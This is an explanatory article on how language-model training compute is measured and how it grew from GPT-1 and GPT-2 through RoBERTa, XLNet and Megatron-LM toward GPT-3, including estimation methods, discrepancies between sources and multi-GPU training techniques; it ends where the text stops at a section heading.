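# The growth of language-model training compute in 2019 and 2020, from GPT-2 to GPT-3

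## How training compute is measured and estimated

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, which read and write text, it rose about 165-fold in fifteen months, from roughly 2e21 operations for GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, to 3.14e23 for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. (1e21 is a one followed by 21 zeros.) Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook also introduced large models in between. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) observed that each increase in model size had brought better results, which partly explains why companies kept paying for larger models.

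Developers often did not publish how much compute they used for training. Analysts later estimated many of these totals from facts about the model or the machines, and the results depend on the method they used.

### The units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data, a statistics site, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of FLOPs a machine does each second. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "flops" for both.

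AI researchers also use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done by a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64e19 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, rounds this up to 1e20 in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The rounded figure is about 16% too high. A model's training compute usually includes only the training of the final version and excludes experiments and failed runs.

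### What the arithmetic is for

The models of this period are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 96 in the largest. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from one token's list to another's, and multiplication by large matrices recombines the numbers. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The entries of the matrices are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

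Training begins with random parameters. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. A batch is the text processed between one parameter adjustment and the next, which was half a million tokens for the smallest GPT-3 model. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The smallest GPT-3 model read 300 billion tokens, or about 600,000 batches. Some models of the period, such as Google's BERT, learned to fill in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one, but the arithmetic is much the same.

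### Counting the operations

A matrix that turns a list of N numbers into a list of M numbers has N × M parameters. Processing one token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × N × M FLOP in total. Nearly all the parameters of a large transformer are in such matrices, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The backward pass costs twice as much, because every layer has to produce two results. One is how the loss changes with the layer's own parameters, which the program needs for the adjustment. The other is how the loss changes with the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs before it can do its own sum. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. That makes 4 FLOP per parameter per token going backward and 6 altogether. Changing the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but it happens once per batch, and spread over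 half a million tokens it comes to almost nothing. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

"Tokens" means tokens read, so a text that the model reads twice counts twice.

Brown and colleagues applied this rule to 17 models in an appendix. GPT-3 Small, the smallest GPT-3 model, has 125 million parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.25e8 × 3e11 = 2.25e20 FLOP, or 2.6 petaflop/s-days. The full GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, which gives 3.14e23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

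The rule deliberately omits the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. Brown and colleagues ignore it because, they say, it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in the models they analysed. That figure looks right for the large models but too low for the small ones. Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer implies that these comparisons add only about 3% to the compute of the forward pass with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, lists of 12,288 numbers, passages of 2,048 tokens), but about 30% with those of GPT-3 Small (12 layers, lists of 768 numbers). Both percentages roughly halve if one accounts for each token in a GPT model looking only at the tokens before it. The omission therefore makes little difference to estimates for models close in size to the largest of 2020.

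The formula needs adjusting for two kinds of model. T5, which Google published in October 2019, is an encoder-decoder model. Half of its parameters process the input and the other half generate the output, so each token passes through only one half, and the multiplier is 3 instead of 6. For T5-11B, with 11 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that gives 3.3e22 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the parameters used on each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion on each token takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 10 billion, and using the total parameter count would overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

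### Working from the hardware

Sometimes the developer has not disclosed enough about the model or its data to count anything. The machines offer another way in:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the maximum speed listed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. If 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e14 FLOP/s, run for ten days (864,000 seconds) at 30% utilisation, the total is 1,000 × 1e14 × 864,000 × 0.3, or about 2.6e22 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, it would be about 4.3e22 FLOP.

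Real training runs fall well short of the peak speed on a chip's datasheet. Chips often wait for data from memory and, in large clusters, for results from other chips. Some workloads also do not divide evenly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of its model database, gives 30–50% of peak as the typical utilisation for large distributed runs. Published values for the years around GPT-3 fit that range or fall a little below it. OpenAI assumed 33% in its earlier analysis *AI and Compute*, and a 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3 at about 25%. Utilisation has not changed much since. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55% in between. If that list is representative, better utilisation could have at most doubled training compute,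 and the 165-fold rise needed more chips, faster chips or longer runs.

Analysts use "utilisation" for two different ratios. Model FLOP utilisation includes only the arithmetic that contributes to training the model, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes everything the chips execute, even work that has no effect on the finished model, such as recomputing a value to save memory. Model FLOP utilisation is the right ratio for the formula above, and Epoch AI prefers it where it is available.

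A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. The V100, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and is much slower with 32-bit ones. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days, but did not specify the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits and 30% utilisation and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the number format could alone change the result by a factor of four.

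Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the numbers, because counting requires no guess about utilisation. The two methods can agree closely. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the count gives 8.4e23 FLOP. Training also took 1.72 million GPU-hours, from which Epoch AI estimates 7.7e23 FLOP at an assumed 40% utilisation. The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because it depends on that assumption. At peak speed the chips could have done 1.93e24 FLOP in that time, so the counted total implies a utilisation of about 43%.

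### How far two estimates can differ

Estimates of RoBERTa-Large's training compute differ by about a factor of two. Facebook and the University of Washington built the model in 2019 using the design of BERT, Google's 2018 model, but trained it for much longer. Brown and colleagues put its training compute at 4.26e21 FLOP, or 49 petaflop/s-days, while Epoch AI's table of models lists 8.5e21 FLOP.

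Epoch AI's total for RoBERTa, 8.5e21 FLOP, is 2.0 times the figure from Brown and colleagues. Brown and colleagues list their inputs (355 million parameters, 2 trillion tokens, 6 FLOP for each parameter and token), while Epoch AI's table has only the total. Both sources count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so a difference in that convention does not explain the gap. The choice of training run does not seem to explain it either. The developers lengthened training from 100,000 steps to 300,000 and then 500,000, according to the passage reproduced in VentureBeat's *Facebook AI's RoBERTa improves Google's BERT pretraining methods* (2019). If the 2 trillion tokens belong to the longest run, counting a shorter one would lower the total, but Epoch AI's total is higher. Reaching 8.5e21 by counting operations would require 4 trillion tokens. The cause is unknown, but someone may have doubled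 the token count, or the figure may be a hardware estimate that happens to be twice as large.

For BERT-Large, by contrast, the GPT-3 paper gives the higher estimate, 5.33e20 FLOP, compared with 2.8e20 in Epoch AI's table. Such differences affect measured growth, which is calculated by dividing one estimate by another. From BERT-Large to RoBERTa-Large, training compute grew 8-fold by the GPT-3 paper's estimates and 30-fold by Epoch AI's.

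Gaps of this size are normal in this field. Epoch AI attaches a confidence rating to its entries, and even the best rating, "Confident", means a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. "Likely" means a factor of ten and "Speculative" a factor of 31. Many entries will be more accurate than their rating suggests, since "Confident" also covers models whose developers reported everything. A factor of three is small compared with the 165-fold difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models.

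### The models from GPT-1 to GPT-3

The dates, compute totals and chip counts below come from Epoch AI's table. Megatron-LM's parameter count comes from its name, and the others come from Brown and colleagues, who round some of them. A dash marks a figure missing from both sources.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 100 million | 1.8e19 | 8 |
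| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 355 million | 2.8e20 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9e21 | – |
| XLNet | Carnegie Mellon, Google | June 2019 | – | 6.2e21 | – |
| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook, University of Washington | July 2019 | 355 million | 8.5e21 | 1,024 |
| Megatron-LM 8.3B | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 9.1e21 | 512 |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3e22 | 512 |
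| Meena | Google | January 2020 | – | 1.1e23 | 1,024 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.6e22 | 256 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1e23 | 10,000 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. RoBERTa-Large has less than a quarter of GPT-2's parameters but, by these figures, took more than four times the compute to train, because it was trained on much more text. Turing-NLG had the most parameters of these models when Microsoft announced it, but it took about half the compute of T5-11B. Chip counts are also a poor guide, because the table mixes Nvidia's GPUs with Google's own chips and the runs lasted for different lengths of time.

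Some entries are doubtful. Epoch AI also lists a smaller Megatron-LM, with 1.2 billion parameters, at 1.1e22 FLOP on a single chip. A V100 would need nearly three years to do that much computation, even at its full 16-bit peak, so either the chip count or the total must be wrong.

The estimate for Meena, a Google chatbot, affects the picture of growth more than any other entry. If 1.1e23 is right, training compute had already grown 58-fold from GPT-2 by January 2020, and GPT-3 used less than three times as much as Meena. Without Meena, the largest total before GPT-3 is T5-11B's, and GPT-3 used more than nine times as much seven months later.

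## 2018 to mid-2019: GPT-2 and what was expected of compute

On 16 May 2018, a month before GPT-1 appeared, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018). They reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in capacity about every two years, would have produced only a 7-fold increase. The first version of the post gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the next day by the research group AI Impacts, preserves the older wording and notes that the group had not checked the calculations.

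### The 3.4-month doubling time

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image classifier to the Go program DeepMind published in 2017. Amodei and Hernandez picked about 15 systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. They estimated compute by counting operations where they could and from the hardware used otherwise, and checked one method against the other when possible. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7e17 and 5.0e17 FLOP.

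Other estimates were much rougher. For Google's neural translation system, Amodei and Hernandez knew what hardware had trained a research version, but the production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more text, with one pass through it instead of ten. That meant 10 to 100 times more compute, so they multiplied the research version's compute by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100.

They aimed to estimate each total within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size have little effect on the trend. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are about 18 doublings apart, and if both estimates were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between about 2.9 and 4.1 months. The choice of systems matters more. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master used over ten times as much compute as any model before them, so the top of the chart depends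 heavily on one company's Go programs. Analysts who later used larger samples measured slower growth.

Better chips explained only part of the increase. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results in the chart came from one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but splitting each batch among more chips brought diminishing returns. After that, researchers learned to train with much larger batches, and some methods, such as having a program generate its own training data by playing games, could use a very large number of chips at once.

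Amodei and Hernandez saw several reasons why the trend might continue. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could combine the new ways of using many chips. Companies also spent most of their neural-network compute on running finished models, so they already had many chips that they could use for training instead. The post concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

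Cost was the obvious objection to expecting such growth to continue, and OpenAI raised it too. It believed that the largest training runs of the day used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI considered the absolute limits to be far away. But at tenfold growth a year, a $5 million cluster would become a $1 trillion cluster in a little over five years if chips got no cheaper, and falling prices would delay this only somewhat. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued in July 2018 that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI's view was not very different, since it expected only "several more years" of such growth.

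### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Language models were far below this limit. If AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, it used about 1.5e23 FLOP. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on eight GPUs, used 1.8e19 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 8,000 times less. OpenAI's analysis listed the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, at 7.7e18 FLOP, among important results that had needed only modest compute.

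Google's BERT-Large followed in October 2018. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) describes BERT's training as one million batches of 256 passages, each up to 512 tokens long, or at most 131 billion tokens in total. With 355 million parameters, the counting rule gives 2.8e20 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure and is about 16 times GPT-1's. The GPT-3 paper's figure of 5.33e20 FLOP would require 250 billion tokens, nearly twice as many. The true total is probably lower than either figure, because Google used shorter passages for the first 90% of training.

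GPT-2 came out four months after BERT and took an estimated 1.9e21 FLOP to train. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. Together these imply a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, and the estimates for the two models differ by a factor of 106. GPT-2 still used only about an eightieth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so the rapid growth of language models in this period was partly catching up with the compute others had already used for Go.

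In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same text and called the largest GPT-2. They collected the text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a rough measure of other users' approval. After they removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles, the collection, which they called WebText, contained about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

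They then tested the models on existing benchmarks without training them on the benchmarks' data. The table below shows results from two of these. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

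| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 46.0% | 35.1 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 24 | 55.5% | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 36 | 60.1% | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 63.2% | 8.6 | 17.5 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. Radford and colleagues raised its LAMBADA accuracy by filtering out very common words that could not plausibly end a passage. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.7%.

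Radford and colleagues described the improvement with size as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of the parameters brings about the same gain. Their results only partly support this. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell by roughly 15–20% per doubling across the whole range. On LAMBADA, the gain in accuracy per doubling shrank from about 6 percentage points to 4 and then 3. On one test of filling in missing nouns in children's books, the second-largest model scored 93.5% and GPT-2 scored 93.3%. Larger models were nearly always better, but four sizes were too few to show how far the gains would continue.

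GPT-2 could also do some tasks it had not been specifically trained for, though often badly. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in one test, while the smallest model got no more than 1.0%. Its translations from French into English scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without translated examples. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from each article.

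Radford and colleagues found that all four models underfit WebText, meaning that they still had more to learn from it. An overfit model has learned the details of its training text so closely that it does much better on that text than on anything new. These models performed similarly on the training text and on text held back for testing. Performance on both improved with model size, and performance on the held-back text was still improving with more training. A larger model or a longer run, either of which would have required more compute, would therefore probably have helped. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected further gains from more compute and data.

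### Estimating GPT-2's compute

OpenAI did not publish enough information to calculate how much compute training GPT-2 took. The GPT-2 paper includes the model's dimensions and the batch size, 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, but not the number of batches, the hardware or the length of the run. The acknowledgements include thanks to a group of Google employees for help with "training infrastructure", which suggests that OpenAI used Google's chips.

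In June 2019, Synced (2019), an AI news site, cited a report in *The Register* that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 256 cores of TPU v3, the third generation of Google's AI chip, at a rental price of $256 an hour. Synced added that OpenAI had not specified how long the training took. An *Ask HN* thread by sharemywin on the forum Hacker News includes an estimate of $2,048 an hour, which treats every core as a complete rental unit, followed by a correction. Google rented out TPU v3 in units of eight cores for $8 an hour, so 256 cores were 32 units and cost $256 an hour.

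The figure for GPT-2's training time comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI trained the model on 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000, which works out to $256 an hour.

Either method of estimation can lead to Epoch AI's figure of 1.9e21 FLOP for GPT-2, but each needs a guess:

- Counting operations requires about 205 billion tokens, or some 390,000 batches. WebText contains very roughly 10 billion tokens, if a token averages four characters, so the model would have read everything about 20 times.
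- Working from the hardware requires a utilisation of 20%. The 256 cores are 128 chips, each with a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s, and in a week they could have done 9.5e21 FLOP.

A utilisation of 20% is plausible for a company running a new model on another company's chips, but the typical range is 30–50%. At 30–50%, GPT-2 would have taken 2.9e21 to 4.8e21 FLOP, and GPT-3 would have used 66 to 110 times as much compute instead of 165 times. If Karpathy's numbers are right, the usual account may overstate the growth by up to a factor of 2.5, though the growth would still be very large.

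### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

OpenAI at first released only the smallest of the four models because it worried about misuse. It also withheld the dataset and the training code. It released the 345-million-parameter model in May 2019 and the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped that withholding it would at least limit how many organisations could at first.

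The dataset was an obstacle only briefly. In 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made a 38 GB open copy of WebText and trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenGPT-2. Chips were a greater obstacle for anyone without a budget, but developers could sometimes use them for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an individual developer describes asking Google's research cloud programme for more computing power whenever the project ran short, and usually getting it. At one point the developer had a cluster of 512 TPU v3 cores, twice as many as OpenAI had reportedly used.

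GPT-2 was cheap for a company to train. Synced put the cost of training BERT at $6,912. GPT-2 cost about six times as much and, by Epoch AI's estimates, took about seven times the compute. The price per FLOP therefore barely changed between the two models, and nearly all of the increase in compute came from spending more money. Companies could spend much more, since the largest AI projects already used hardware worth millions.

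Reproducing GPT-2 has since become far cheaper. In 2024, Karpathy used his program llm.c to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024). He used eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and 10 billion tokens. By the counting rule, this took about 7e18 FLOP, less than half of GPT-1's total.

By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model as good as the full GPT-2 for about $73. Training with his newer program, nanochat, took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, the Nvidia GPUs that succeeded the A100. By the standard in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a model is as good as GPT-2 if it beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. Such a model could still be worse than GPT-2 at things that CORE does not measure.

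The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, and cheaper hardware explains only a small part of that. In 2019, $43,000 paid for chips that could do at most 9.5e21 FLOP in the time available. In 2026, $73 paid for at most 8.7e19 FLOP, given the H100's peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A dollar therefore bought about five times as much peak computation, while the run needed about 110 times less of it. Better utilisation must explain some of that 110-fold reduction. If nanochat used half of its chips' peak speed and OpenAI a fifth, utilisation accounts for a factor of 2.5, which leaves about 44 for better training methods and better text. The choice of text alone can make a large difference. In March 2026, switching to a different dataset cut nanochat's record from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

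The latest documented record is 1.65 hours. Apidog, a software vendor, reports that time and a cost of $48, and *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), a set of AI-generated notes from June, gives the same time. Neither is a strong source, and the cost looks wrong. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy paid in January, 1.65 hours would cost about $40, and $48 would be the cost of the earlier two-hour run.

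### XLNet and RoBERTa: the same design, trained for longer

In mid-2019, two research groups showed how much a model could improve without getting larger. XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon and Google, is about the same size as BERT-Large but is trained differently. BERT fills in blanks and predicts each one separately, while XLNet predicts tokens one after another in a random order, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap as well as its own earlier predictions.

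Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) first trained XLNet with the same data and settings as BERT, to measure the effect of the method alone. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages that includes some questions with no answer, XLNet scored 87.8 out of 100 and the best of three BERT variants scored 85.5. They then trained XLNet on about ten times as much text, using four times as many passages as in BERT's training, which raised its score to 88.8.

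Epoch AI's estimate for XLNet, 6.2e21 FLOP, probably describes a later run rather than this one. The June 2019 version was trained on about 520 billion tokens, for which the counting rule gives 1.1e21 FLOP. Yang and colleagues later revised the paper and trained the model again with batches four times as large, which took 5.5 days on 512 TPU v3 chips. The rule gives 4.5e21 FLOP for that run. This is much closer to Epoch AI's total, especially since the rule leaves out some extra arithmetic that XLNet's method needs. The revised paper includes test results from December 2019, so language models may not have reached 6e21 FLOP as early as June.

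Liu and colleagues tested how good BERT would have been with better training, and called the result RoBERTa. They kept BERT-Large's architecture and its fill-in-the-blanks task, but dropped a second task in which BERT judged whether two pieces of text belonged together. They also varied which tokens they blanked out each time the model read a passage, used much larger batches and, in the later runs, trained on ten times as much text.

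The table gives their scores on SQuAD 2.0 and on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The token and compute figures are calculated from the batch sizes using the counting rule, and those for BERT are upper limits.

| Run | Text | Batches | Tokens read | Compute (FLOP) | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 13 GB | 1,000,000 | 0.13 trillion | 2.8e20 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
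| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 100,000 | 0.42 trillion | 8.9e20 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 100,000 | 0.42 trillion | 8.9e20 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, longer | 160 GB | 300,000 | 1.3 trillion | 2.7e21 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, longest | 160 GB | 500,000 | 2.1 trillion | 4.5e21 | 89.4 | 90.2 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". The table supports this, but most of the improvement came at the first step. RoBERTa gained 5.5 points on SQuAD 2.0 with about three times BERT's compute and nearly the same text, though some of that gain must be due to the changes in method. Training on ten times as much text added 0.4 points, and training five times longer added another 1.7. More compute kept helping, but by the end each extra point took much more of it.

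The larger batches also made it practical to train on more chips. The usual way to train on many chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. A batch of 256 passages is too small to occupy 1,024 GPUs this way, but a batch of 8,192 gives each GPU eight passages. Liu and colleagues tested batch sizes on a smaller model while keeping total compute fixed. Batches of about 2,000 and 8,000 passages both led to better predictions than batches of 256, so using more chips did not have to make the model worse.

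The RoBERTa paper also clears up part of the disagreement over the model's compute. The longest run processed about 2.1 trillion tokens, so the GPT-3 paper's total does refer to that run. The hardware does little to explain Epoch AI's higher figure, because 100,000 batches took 1,024 V100s about a day, which implies a utilisation of only 8%. Assuming the usual 30%, and five days for the longest run, would give 1.7e22 FLOP, nearly four times the GPT-3 paper's total.

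RoBERTa beat the original XLNet on most tests, which raised doubts about the value of XLNet's new method. Yang and colleagues responded by retraining XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, and it moved ahead again, scoring 90.6 on SQuAD 2.0 against RoBERTa's 89.4. The method did make a difference, but this was clear only when the models were compared at similar compute. Neither group had reached the point where more training stopped helping. Liu and colleagues thought even their longest run would probably have benefited from more training, and Yang and colleagues found that XLNet still underfit its text after 5.5 days.

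## September 2019 to February 2020: training one model across many GPUs

RoBERTa and XLNet were no larger than BERT-Large, but used more compute because they were trained on more text. Training much larger models was harder, because an ordinary training program keeps the whole model in the memory of every GPU it uses. Nvidia's V100 had at most 32 GB of memory, barely enough to train a model the size of GPT-2. Between September 2019 and February 2020, Nvidia and Microsoft published methods for splitting one model across many GPUs and used them to train models of 8.3 billion and 17 billion parameters.

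### Why one GPU was not enough

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 GB as 16-bit numbers. Training needs much more memory, because the program also has to keep several other numbers for every parameter. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter for the usual method:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which is how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly
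- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter adjustments. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps the running averages and uses them to set how far each parameter moves.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | V100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 24 GB | 1 |
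| 8.3 billion (Megatron-LM) | 133 GB | 5 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 2,800 GB | 88 |

These totals leave out activations, the results from each layer that the program saves for the backward pass. For GPT-2 and a batch of 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens, activations take up about 60 GB. Activation checkpointing, which saves only some of these results and recomputes the rest when needed, cuts this to about 8 GB. The recomputation amounts to another forward pass, so it adds about a third to the arithmetic. Even with checkpointing, GPT-2 would need 24 + 8 = 32 GB, the V100's entire memory, leaving no room for temporary storage. In practice, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters.

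Adding GPUs does not solve this problem under data parallelism, because each GPU holds a full copy of the model. A thousand V100s have 32,000 GB of memory in total, over eleven times the 2,800 GB that GPT-3 needs by this count, but each GPU has only 32 GB and would have to hold all 2,800 GB.

*Mixed Precision Training* (2017) introduced a way to train with both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The program does the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers but applies the adjustments to a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because a small adjustment can disappear in rounding when added to a 16-bit number. In one test, adjusting the 16-bit parameters directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy. The program also multiplies the loss by a constant so that very small gradients do not round to zero.

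For large models, the main benefit of mixed precision was speed, because the V100 reaches its peak speed only in its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers. Mixed precision also halves the memory for activations, but it does not reduce the 16 bytes per parameter, since training entirely with 32-bit numbers would also take 4 bytes each for the parameter, the gradient and the two averages.

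### Tensor parallelism in Megatron-LM

In September 2019, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Nvidia, described what is now called tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside every layer among several GPUs. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow could already do something similar, but developers had to rewrite their models for it and rely on a special compiler. Nvidia's method needed only a few changes to an ordinary program.

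Every transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part multiplies each token's list of numbers by one matrix, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and then multiplies by another matrix. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the first matrix expands each list from 3,072 numbers to 12,288 and the second shrinks it back to 3,072. Eight GPUs share this work as follows:

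1. Every GPU starts with the full list of 3,072 numbers for each token.
2. Each GPU holds an eighth of the columns of the first matrix. One column produces one output number, so each GPU computes 1,536 of the 12,288 numbers.
3. Each GPU applies GeLU to its own 1,536 numbers.
4. Each GPU holds the rows of the second matrix that multiply the numbers it already has. This gives it a list of 3,072 partial sums.
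5. The GPUs add their lists together in an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every GPU with the total.

The GPUs can wait until the last step to communicate only because the first matrix is split by columns. If it were split by rows, each GPU would have only part of the sum for each number before applying GeLU. Suppose two GPUs had partial sums of 3 and −5. The total is −2, which GeLU turns into roughly zero, but applying GeLU to each part and then adding would give about 3. The GPUs would therefore need an extra all-reduce before applying GeLU.

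Attention is easier to divide because a transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The 8.3-billion-parameter model has 24 heads in each layer, so each of the eight GPUs computes three. Each GPU then multiplies its results by its own rows of the matrix that combines the heads, and another all-reduce adds the partial sums.

Each layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Megatron-LM also uses activation checkpointing, which repeats the forward pass and its two all-reduces. With 72 layers, this comes to 432 all-reduces per batch.

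### Fast links between GPUs

All this communication is practical only between GPUs with very fast connections. Nvidia used DGX-2H servers, each with 16 V100s. Inside a server, the GPUs exchanged data at 300 GB per second. Each server connected to the others through eight adapters of 12.5 GB per second each, so its 16 GPUs shared 100 GB per second.

In the 8.3-billion-parameter run, each group of eight GPUs processed eight passages of 1,024 tokens per batch. The 432 all-reduces in each batch moved about 43 GB through each GPU. At 300 GB per second, that would take roughly 0.15 seconds, out of about 2.6 seconds for the whole batch. Over a single 12.5 GB-per-second adapter, it would take about 3.5 seconds, longer than the rest of the batch.

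Nvidia therefore kept each group of eight GPUs inside one server and used data parallelism across servers. Data parallelism needs much less communication because the GPUs average their gradients only once per batch, which moves about 4 GB through each GPU.

When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism to run a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each V100 reached only about 5 trillion FLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak. Shoeybi and colleagues expected a single server to run out of memory above about 16 billion parameters. Tensor parallelism alone was therefore enough to train models roughly ten times the size of GPT-2, but not a hundred times.

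Splitting the work among more GPUs also leaves each one with less to do between exchanges of data. Shoeybi and colleagues tested this with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, keeping the batch size fixed. Two GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, but eight were only 2.98 times as fast as one.

### The 8.3-billion-parameter run

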